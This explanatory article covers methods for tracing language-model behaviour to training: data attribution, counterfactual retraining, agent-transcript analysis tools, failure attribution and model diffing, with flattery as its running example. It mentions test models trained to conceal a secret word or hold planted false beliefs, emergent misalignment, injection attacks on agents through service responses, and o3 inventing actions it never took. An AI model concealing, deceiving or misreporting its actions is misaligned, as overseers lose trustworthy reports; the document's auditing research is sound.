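# Tools for finding out what fine-tuning examples and pretraining change in a language model

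## What training changes in a language model and how to ask about it

Training data attribution and model diffing trace a language model's behaviour back to its training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour, while model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find differences. Developers use both, along with simpler methods such as text search and retraining, when a model does something nobody asked it to do.

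Suppose a developer notices that the new version of a chat model opens many of its answers by praising the question, which the old version rarely did. Between the two versions, the team changed several datasets, about two million examples in total, none of which contains an instruction to give praise. A few thousand examples may happen to contain praise, or the people who rated answers may have liked it. Or the model may have learned to give praise from web text long before, and the latest training only made it more frequent.

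*Not X, but When* (2026) studies language models' overuse of the "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin. Models available only through a paid interface, whose training outsiders cannot inspect, used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Twelve openly available checkpoints from five model families used it 0 to 1.41 times, and ten of them stayed below 0.5.

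### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how much data each stage uses, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage in *Olmo 3*. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question answering. The term "mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general text. Such a phase is typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. Olmo 3 is then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size,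 so that it can handle longer text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. The larger Olmo 3 Think model, which has 32 billion weights, was trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 such pairs by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. The pairs therefore also include any other differences between the two models, such as in style or length.

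In reinforcement learning, developers supply prompts and a way of scoring responses, and the model writes the text it learns from. Each scored response is called a rollout. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts, with automatic checks to score mathematics and code and another language model to judge open-ended chat. When all rollouts for a prompt get the same score, the training code drops them because they give no direction for improvement. Whether the model learns anything from a prompt therefore depends on what it can already do when the prompt comes up.

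The size of a training stage does not reliably predict its effect. The Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights scored 23.5 on a composite of mathematics tests after pretraining and 59.8 after mid-training, which added less than 2% to the tokens. The long-text stage then lowered the score to 54.4. The stages also overlap in the kinds of data they use. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix, so a habit that seems to come from fine-tuning may have formed before it.

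### Updates, adapters, checkpoints and activations

In every stage the weights change in small steps. The training code takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For next-token prediction the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: 2.30 if p was 0.10, and 0.69 if it was 0.50. The gradient of the loss is the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly raise it, so the code moves the weights the other way. In the notation of Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, lightly simplified, one step of plain gradient descent is

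θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, ηₜ for the step size (the learning rate), ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) for the loss on example zᵢ, and wᵢ for the importance given to that example, normally 1. The sum runs over the batch. Language models mostly train with Adam, a variant that also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and rescales each weight's step accordingly.

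The gradient of an example depends on the current weights θₜ, and therefore on all the training before it, so the same text pushes the weights in different directions at step 1,000 and at step 1,000,000. Each example is also a tiny part of training. Pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 model consisted of about 1.5 million updates, each on a batch of about 4 million tokens, so a 1,000-token document supplies about one four-thousandth of a single update.

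Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while keeping its original weights frozen. It adds an adapter, the scaled product of two thin matrices B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + (α/r)·BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, about 1.6% as many. The adapters contain everything that fine-tuning changed, so removing them restores the original model.

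A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Activations are the numbers inside the model at a given layer while it processes a text. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the text, so comparing two models' activations requires running both models on the same texts.

### Four questions

The developer with the flattering model could be asking any of four questions. Which data caused the praise? How does the new model differ from the old one? When in training did the change happen? What internal mechanism produces the praise? Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction between asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input and asking why it developed the behaviour at all. They object that most research on model internals only explains why a model gave a certain output.

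To show that data caused a behaviour, someone has to change the data, retrain the model and find that the behaviour changed. A resemblance between the training examples and the behaviour is weaker evidence. A training example full of praise may have had no effect if the model already gave that much praise in that kind of conversation, and an example with no praise in it may have made the model more effusive in general.

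Finding what differs between two models requires only the models and a set of texts to run them on. But the result reflects the combined effect of every change made between them. If a team changed three datasets and the learning rate, it would need further experiments to determine how much each of the four changes contributed to a difference in activations.

Running the same test on a series of checkpoints shows roughly when a change happened. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely the change can be dated. If checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart and each update uses 4 million tokens, a sudden jump between two checkpoints could have happened anywhere in 4 billion tokens of text. Other things, such as the learning rate, may also have changed in that interval.

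A claim about mechanism needs an intervention inside the model, such as switching off a component and checking that the praise stops while other abilities remain. Biderman and colleagues point to work by Chen and colleagues on how language models acquire grammar. Chen and colleagues saw that an internal representation of syntax forms suddenly, shortly before grammatical ability improves. They then altered the training so that the representation formed at another time, and confirmed that it leads to the improvement. This intervention gives much stronger evidence than observing the two together.

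Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A retraining experiment can establish beyond reasonable doubt that 5,000 examples caused the praise without explaining how the model produces it. A researcher may also find the direction in activation space that controls the praise but not know which data created it.

### Counterfactuals: removing, reweighting and rewriting

"This data caused that behaviour" is a claim about a model that different training would have produced. Training can differ in several ways, and Ilyas and Engstrom's weights wᵢ describe most of them. Setting wᵢ = 0 removes example i, and setting it above 1 makes the example count for more. Let f(w) be the value of the behaviour in the model trained with weights w.

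The leave-one-out effect is the difference between f with all the data and f with one example removed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as m(θ*(D)) − m(θ*(D∖z)), where θ*(D) is the model trained on dataset D and m measures the behaviour. A positive value means the example raised the quantity. Removing a group sets many weights to zero instead of one, and the group's effect need not equal the sum of its members' effects. If 5,000 near-identical examples teach the praise, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because 4,999 remain, so each leave-one-out effect is close to zero even though the group effect is large. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this failure to capture group effects among the standing objections to the leave-one-out effect.

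Removing a whole group of examples can also fail to reveal their effect if the remaining data teaches the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still learned to accept the construction because related phrases remained. This shows that the deleted phrases were unnecessary for learning the construction, not that they play no part in learning it when they are present.

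The slope of f at wᵢ = 1 measures how fast f changes as we give example i slightly more weight. Influence functions estimate this slope without retraining. Removing the example changes wᵢ from 1 to 0, and the slope predicts the effect well only if f is close to linear in wᵢ over that range.

Rewriting changes one feature of an example and keeps the rest. The developer could delete the sentence of praise from each response, for instance. This isolates the suspected cause better than removing the examples, which would also remove their facts, length and tone, any of which might matter. In work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, researchers replaced the names of people and places in training text with anonymous labels, and the models failed to learn the associated facts.

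### Fixing the target quantity and the comparison model

Measuring any of these differences requires choosing a number to represent the behaviour. For the praise, it could be the share of answers to 1,000 fixed prompts that open with a compliment, or the log-probability of one particular flattering answer. The share is closer to what users notice, but it changes in jumps, and gradient methods need a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. The log-probability varies smoothly, but it also depends on everything else about that answer, such as its topic and vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scoring against a single test answer favours training examples that share its words, whereas the developer cares about something broader, such as sycophancy. One partial remedy is to use the difference between the log-probabilities of the same answer with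 and without the compliment.

The choice of comparison model matters as much. Suppose the new model opens 30% of its answers with praise, compared with 2% for the model before fine-tuning and 12% for a model fine-tuned without 5,000 suspect examples. The 28-point difference from the first comparison model measures the effect of all the fine-tuning, while the 18-point difference from the second measures the effect of the suspect examples. Part of that second difference could come from the number of updates, since a smaller dataset means fewer of them unless other examples replace those removed. Developers should settle these choices before they see results, because among a dozen possible target quantities and three possible comparison models, some pair will show a difference by chance.

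### Random seeds

A random seed determines the starting values of new weights and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data with different seeds give different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Comparing one model trained with the data to one trained without it therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from random variation between runs.

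Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found out how much this matters after the fact. They were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek and had built five new training corpora in an attempt to raise accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. It also exceeded the usual error bar of ±3.4 points, which covers only the luck of which 1,000 questions are in the test. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes at the conventional 5% level with 90% power, when runs have a standard deviation σ, one needs about

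n = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

runs of each. With σ = 4.4 points that comes to 11 runs for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. An estimate of σ from three runs is rough, but nobody would get from there to one run being enough.

Some quantities are more stable. In the same three runs, the models' written reasoning was in Greek every time, whereas the original models had reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases. A change that large needs few repeated runs to establish. Pretraining also looks fairly stable by broad measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable language modelling across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures the instability by splitting a retrained model's output into its expected value for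 the given data and noise from the seed. The variance of the noise was 3.43 times the variance of the data effect for a small image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times for two small language models. Averaging over R runs divides this ratio by R, so with five runs per dataset the image classifier's ratio is still 0.69.

Those figures come from datasets that differ in many examples at once. A single example has a far smaller effect, but the noise is not much smaller. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences. Each of 50 seeds had one run on all the data and 50 runs with one example missing. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and batch order, which cancels part of the noise. Estimates made without retraining are also noisy. *f-INE*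 (2025) shows that the same example's influence score changes from seed to seed.

Averaging over seeds also means studying what the training recipe tends to produce rather than one particular model. The model that users are complaining about came from one run, with one seed. Ilyas and Engstrom propose holding that seed and the data order fixed and asking how that model would have differed with different training data. Both questions are legitimate, but Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse them. An average can also hide a data point's effect. In a small regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions of individual runs vary far more.

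### Levels of access

What a developer or an outside researcher can ask depends on what they can get hold of.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measuring a behaviour and comparing versions of a model from outside |
| Weights of the final model | Reading activations, computing gradients, intervening inside the model, fine-tuning it further |
| Checkpoints | Comparing the model before and after a stage, and dating a change |
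| Training data | Searching and ranking examples; with the weights as well, scoring them by gradients |
| The whole training run: data order, code, settings, the optimiser's running averages | Repeating the run with one thing changed |

Most models called open are open-weight, meaning the developers publish the final weights but not the training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this hinders research on reinforcement learning. If the undisclosed mid-training data already contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise the score as much as rewards for correct answers, and an outsider cannot tell that this has happened. Fully open releases avoid this problem. Olmo 3 comes with its intermediate checkpoints, the data from every stage, the code and the training logs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer release with checkpoints from each stage,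 and the stages follow much the same order.

Even with full access to a model, retraining it to find out what its examples change is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-weight model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Supervised fine-tuning alone took 36 hours on 256 processors per run, or about $18,000 at the same rate. Repeating that run for each of its 2.25 million examples, leaving out a different one each time and using a single seed, would cost around $41 billion.

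## Finding the behaviour in agent transcripts

Before comparing checkpoints or paying for retraining, a developer has to establish what the model does, how often and in what circumstances. This may take an afternoon of reading answers for a chat model, but it takes longer for an agent. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, receives the result and continues until it finishes the task or hits a limit. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts and runs its tools. The transcript records the whole run in order.

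*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) proposes that debugging start from the transcript, because every agent can produce one, including agents built on closed models, and because many failures are visible nowhere else. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, but an agent that misreads its instructions in the first step may continue for another forty steps and return a wrong answer. The transcript of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, describes single transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Five hundred runs of 100,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, so a language model has to do most of the reading.

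### From a collection of runs to a measured rate

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) released Transluce's tool for this, Docent, as a technical preview in *Introducing Docent*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a similar open-source tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven stages, from defining the purpose of the analysis to using its results. Work in Docent follows much the same stages.

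The developer first loads the runs into one database, along with details such as the model version, the task and the score. Docent takes logs from several evaluation frameworks and can record an agent's model calls as they happen. UK AISI recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before automating anything, to learn what they look like.

The next step is to explore why runs fail. A database query can return the average score by model, but not the reasons for failure. To find those, Transluce suggests clustering in rounds. A model notes the main failure in each transcript, groups the notes into categories, and splits each category until it is specific enough to act on. "Poor tool use" might split into "calls a package the machine lacks" and "ignores the error message".

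Counting a behaviour requires a definition, and people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy, as the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* points out. A rubric is a written procedure for deciding whether each case counts. A rubric for the flattering model of the previous section might count either of the first two sentences if it praises the user or the question, but exclude thanks and any assessment the user asked for. A model judge then applies the rubric to every run. Docent has tools for refining a rubric and for collecting human labels that inform the judge. Inspect Scout's equivalent is a scanner, a function that takes a chosen part of the transcript and returns a result. There are ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that the model has recognised a test, and calls to unavailable tools. The choice of which part to scan matters because a scanner that reads only the reasoning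 will flag plans the agent never carried out.

The judge also makes mistakes, so both tools let developers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample. Suppose a judge catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 2% of runs really contain the behaviour, it flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of them, and nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. With s for the share of true cases it catches and f for the share of other runs it wrongly flags, the developer can correct the rate:

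true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives 2% again. But s and f may differ between two versions of a model. For instance, the new version may word its praise in a way the judge misses. Comparing the two versions therefore requires human labels for both.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a newer version of Docent as a framework for verifiable analysis. Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, but each step of an analysis can cite only what it received directly. If one step summarises 200 transcripts and the next reads only the summaries, the second step can cite the summaries but not the transcripts.

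Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The recommended workflow is to pick out the tasks on which the newer model does worse, compare its failed runs with the older model's successes on those tasks, and check whether the differences account for the gap. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, according to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, and Transluce attributes the whole regression to these time-outs. The time-out rates don't show how many of the timed-out runs would have succeeded with more time, but a rerun with a longer limit would.

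### The search for the decisive step

A rate covers many runs. Failure attribution looks at one failed run and asks which step ruined it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error through a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run in which someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one, keeps everything before it, and lets the later steps adjust. The step to find is the earliest one whose correction rescues the run:

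t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The definition resembles the leave-one-out effect, except that the change is to the agent's history and the weights stay fixed.

The Who&When benchmark has 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that mostly need web research. Some of the failures come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and their transcripts have at most ten steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and their transcripts have up to 130 steps. Three experts read the logs for about 84 hours in total and judged which correction would have made each run succeed, but nobody tested these judgements by making the corrections and rerunning the systems. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

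When given the whole transcript at once, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with 20.6% for random guessing. The best method for finding the exact step was to show GPT-4o the transcript one step at a time. It found the step in 14.2% of cases, hardly better than the 11.6% for random guessing. All four figures are averages over the same settings.

Newer models do much better with plain prompting. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.8% for Claude Opus 5 on the short, algorithm-generated runs and 35.7% on the hand-crafted ones. The percentages imply that the test included only 28 hand-crafted runs, so each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

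Much of the difficulty is that early errors cause later ones. A wrong click may look harmless while the failed attempts to recover from it look terrible, so a judge that rates each step separately will pick one of those attempts instead of the click. Several methods from 2026 therefore trace how steps depend on each other.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which earlier instructions, results or conclusions each step used. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and consequences, and picks the decisive error from the resulting paths. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the error was in the comparison at step 16. DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When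 runs, compared with 43.5% for the best competing method using the same model. When Deng and colleagues withheld only the links along which errors spread and kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links help. On runs of 33 steps or more, though, the full method's accuracy was only 17.2%.

To find the steps that made an agent fail, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has the model write down how the task should go without seeing the intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken assumptions do not bias the search. The method then labels how the suspicious steps relate to each other. A step may build on another, introduce a new error, correct an old one, or lead nowhere. These labels are used to remove candidates whose effects never reached the final answer. For each of the few that remain, the model judges whether correcting it would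 have made the run succeed. FALAT assumes that a failure is caused by a small set of steps, which may not hold when many small errors combine.

A third approach needs no labelled steps for training. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, run failed transcripts through a frozen open model and collect its activations for each step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main directions in which these activations vary describe ordinary behaviour. Their method, SOAP, selects a band of these directions and gives a high error score S to steps that project weakly onto it. It then passes blame backwards:

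S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i)

Here B(i) is the average score of the steps after i, weighted by the model's attention from each of them to step i, and γ sets the strength of the correction. On the short runs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. The method does use some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the band and other settings on a labelled fifth of the data. The choice of band matters, as accuracy was 12.2% when they used all the directions and no correction.

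| Method | Underlying model | Short runs, exact step | Long runs, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One step at a time, no answer supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Plain prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
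| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% (both kinds pooled) | |

The rows use different models and partly different test runs, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, a strong model with a plain prompt does about as well as weaker models with the specialised methods.

### Editing a step and running it again

Some of the remaining error is in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label doubtful in 14. Often the agent had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In seven cases they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

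DoVer uses an experiment instead of a label to test which step made a run fail. It splits the run into attempts, has a model pick a suspected step in each, and rewrites the instruction or plan at that step. It then restores the saved state and lets the agents continue from there, repeating this three times for each edit. The edits turned 17.6% of failed attempts into successes on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on an easier set of research questions, and 49.0% on mathematics problems.

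A failed rerun can also show that a diagnosis was wrong. In one case a model attributed a failure to the web agent not finding a data file. The agent was told to open the file and did, but the run still failed because the agent had already opened that file the first time. Other reruns were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit. This happened in 29% of attempts on the easier research questions and 67% on one part of Who&When. Two recurring causes were that the web agent had no command to scroll to the bottom of a page and could not read PDF files. After Ma and colleagues fixed both, three of the unresolved cases became solvable.

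A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to rescue the run, but it is weaker evidence that the original step caused the failure. The new instruction may contain help that the agent didn't need before. Agents also vary from run to run, so some failed runs would succeed on a second try without an edit. Repeating the edited run doesn't show how often this happens, so the natural control is to rerun the agent from the same state without the edit.

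Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want such controls to become standard. They use a collection of attacks on agents to show how reading transcripts alone can mislead. The attack came through responses from online services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, and 84.9% of the successful attacks came that way. Someone who looked only at the successful attacks could wrongly conclude that agents were especially weak at handling such responses.

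Restoring a saved state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copies matched the originals by checksum and always agreed with each other. But they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% did. The snapshots didn't include the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores were the same in all cases, so checking only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

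### What the written reasoning leaves out

A transcript shows what the agent did but not what changed in the weights. The agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its actions, because it is also text generated by the model, and training may have shaped it separately from the behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in models acting as judges. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick out the decisive step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's own answers identified it in 14.3% with the best of three prompts. Some of the probe's success may come from what it learned from labelled examples. But when Zheng and colleagues strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the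 answer, the model's own score rose to 30.2%, which shows that its activations held usable information its answers had left out.

The scaffold's log of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own account for factual questions, such as whether the agent ran a test. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* points to an investigation of how OpenAI's o3 model makes up actions it never took.

### Environment, scaffold, prompt or model

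A failure in a transcript may have nothing to do with training. Researchers can find out by changing one part of the set-up while keeping the weights the same.

The environment is often the easiest cause to check. Using Docent, Transluce found that GPT-4o was calling software packages that the test machine lacked on InterCode, a benchmark used to assess hacking ability. It reports that installing them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This gain came from changing the environment, so it isn't evidence about GPT-4o's training. The same analysis found that the model wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures. Installing the missing packages makes such failures less frequent, but the reaction comes from the model and could be worth tracing to its training.

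Developers test the scaffold by running the same model in a different one. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR then looked at tasks on which the companies' own scaffolds did worse than METR's default scaffolds, to check whether a scaffold was broken. The web agent without a scroll command had this kind of fault, which retraining data could not have explained.

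The prompt includes everything the model reads during the run: system instructions, user messages, tool results and stored memories. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 1,300 transcripts with the component mainly responsible for an action. One of their reference methods removes each component in turn and measures the effect. This is leave-one-out again, but it requires running the model instead of retraining it.

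The prompt and the weights need testing together. Suppose the team behind the flattering model also rewrote the system prompt between versions to ask for a warmer tone. It can run both models with both prompts on the same 1,000 questions. Suppose the old model opens 2% of answers with praise under the old prompt and 4% under the new one, while the new model does so in 27% and 30%. The prompt then accounts for two or three percentage points and the new weights for at least 25, so the team has reason to examine the training data. If the new model had instead stayed at 3% under the old prompt and the old model had risen to 29% under the new one, the team could simply have edited the prompt.

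## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Once the same-prompt test has shown that the flattery comes from the new weights, the developer has two versions of the model to compare, each with billions of weights, most of which may have changed slightly. Model diffing is the search for the differences that matter. Researchers expect fine-tuning to change only a small part of what a model does, and a small change should be easier to understand than a whole model. The base model in this comparison is the one fine-tuning started from, even if it was already a chat model.

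### Subtracting the activations

The simplest way to compare the insides of two models is to subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They take the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of web text, record both models' activations in the middle layer, and average the difference at each token position j:

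δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

Two methods turn these vectors into words. The logit lens treats δⱼ as the model's final activation and reads off the tokens it would make likely. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δⱼ into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats each of several words, so that the next word the model predicts tends to name what the vector represents. Minder and colleagues also use the vector to steer the fine-tuned model, adding αδⱼ to the activations at every position while it writes an answer, with α as large as possible without making the text incoherent. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

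One test model had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

They examined 33 models with planted behaviours, which researchers train in on purpose so that they know the right answer. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice and had become harmful in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat-loving model. The models had from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

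To test whether these clues help, the researchers gave them to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject and higher grades required details. The agents without ADL saw the models' ordinary answers to 20 prompts instead.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
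|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The guessing-game models were an exception, because they talked openly about the game and the agents without ADL did well on them too.

ADL takes little compute: it needs only one pass of each model over some short texts. It also needs no knowledge of the training data, and its vectors can be used to score training examples. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a network trained to put activations into sentences, so it describes the difference in sentences rather than lists of tokens. These descriptions named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models tested.

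### Why narrow training is easy to read

All these test models learned from narrow data, which may be why the method works so well on them. If every fine-tuning document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by favoring cake-related text everywhere, even in the first words of a page about football.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by running the fine-tuned model with the part of its activations along δⱼ replaced by the base model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the constant shift along δⱼ was helping on that data. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of the three, as one would expect from overfitting. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that swapping in the base model's values along other directions also did damage, and the result for web text was unclear.

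They then mixed web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 documents of false facts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web documents, no agent's average grade was above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, and Llama 3.2 1B was affected most. Its traces were down to the level of an untouched model with only 4,000 web documents.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The agent did about as well when the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The narrow final training on false facts had masked the much larger and broader chat training. The 91% result is therefore weak evidence of how well ADL works on ordinary post-training, and a developer whose fine-tuning data contains two million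 varied examples would have little reason to be reassured if ADL returned nothing about praise.

Comparing outputs copes better with diluted data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use logits, the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For each token v and each context x in a sample of web text they compute

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

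Diff Mining lists the tokens whose likelihood rises most at each position and counts how often each token appears in the lists. For example, "cake" might go from extremely unlikely to slightly less unlikely in a sentence about football. That change is too small to notice by sampling text, but it adds up over thousands of positions. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and helped the agent earn better grades, at every mixture up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with many injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases.

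The method can also group tokens that rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and comments in Python code, one group held baking words, another held coding words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. The third group is more encouraging than the other two for a developer looking for unintended habits, because nobody had meant to teach the model about headings.

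### Crosscoders

ADL averages over texts, so it finds changes that occur across all of them. If the fine-tuned model flatters people only when they show it their own work, most of that change will be lost in the average. A crosscoder separates changes by the contexts in which they occur.

It builds on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features, called latents, out of a learned set of many thousands. Each latent has a direction in activation space and a strength that depends on the text. A crosscoder gives each latent one strength fⱼ(x) for both models but two directions, bⱼ in the base model and cⱼ in the chat model. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the activations as

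h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ and h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

The original version, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the crosscoder to minimise

‖h_base − Σⱼ fⱼ bⱼ‖² + ‖h_chat − Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, the L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its strength and the length of its two directions. This keeps the number of active latents small.

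A latent that only the chat model uses should have a long cⱼ and a bⱼ of almost no length. The usual measure is the relative norm difference:

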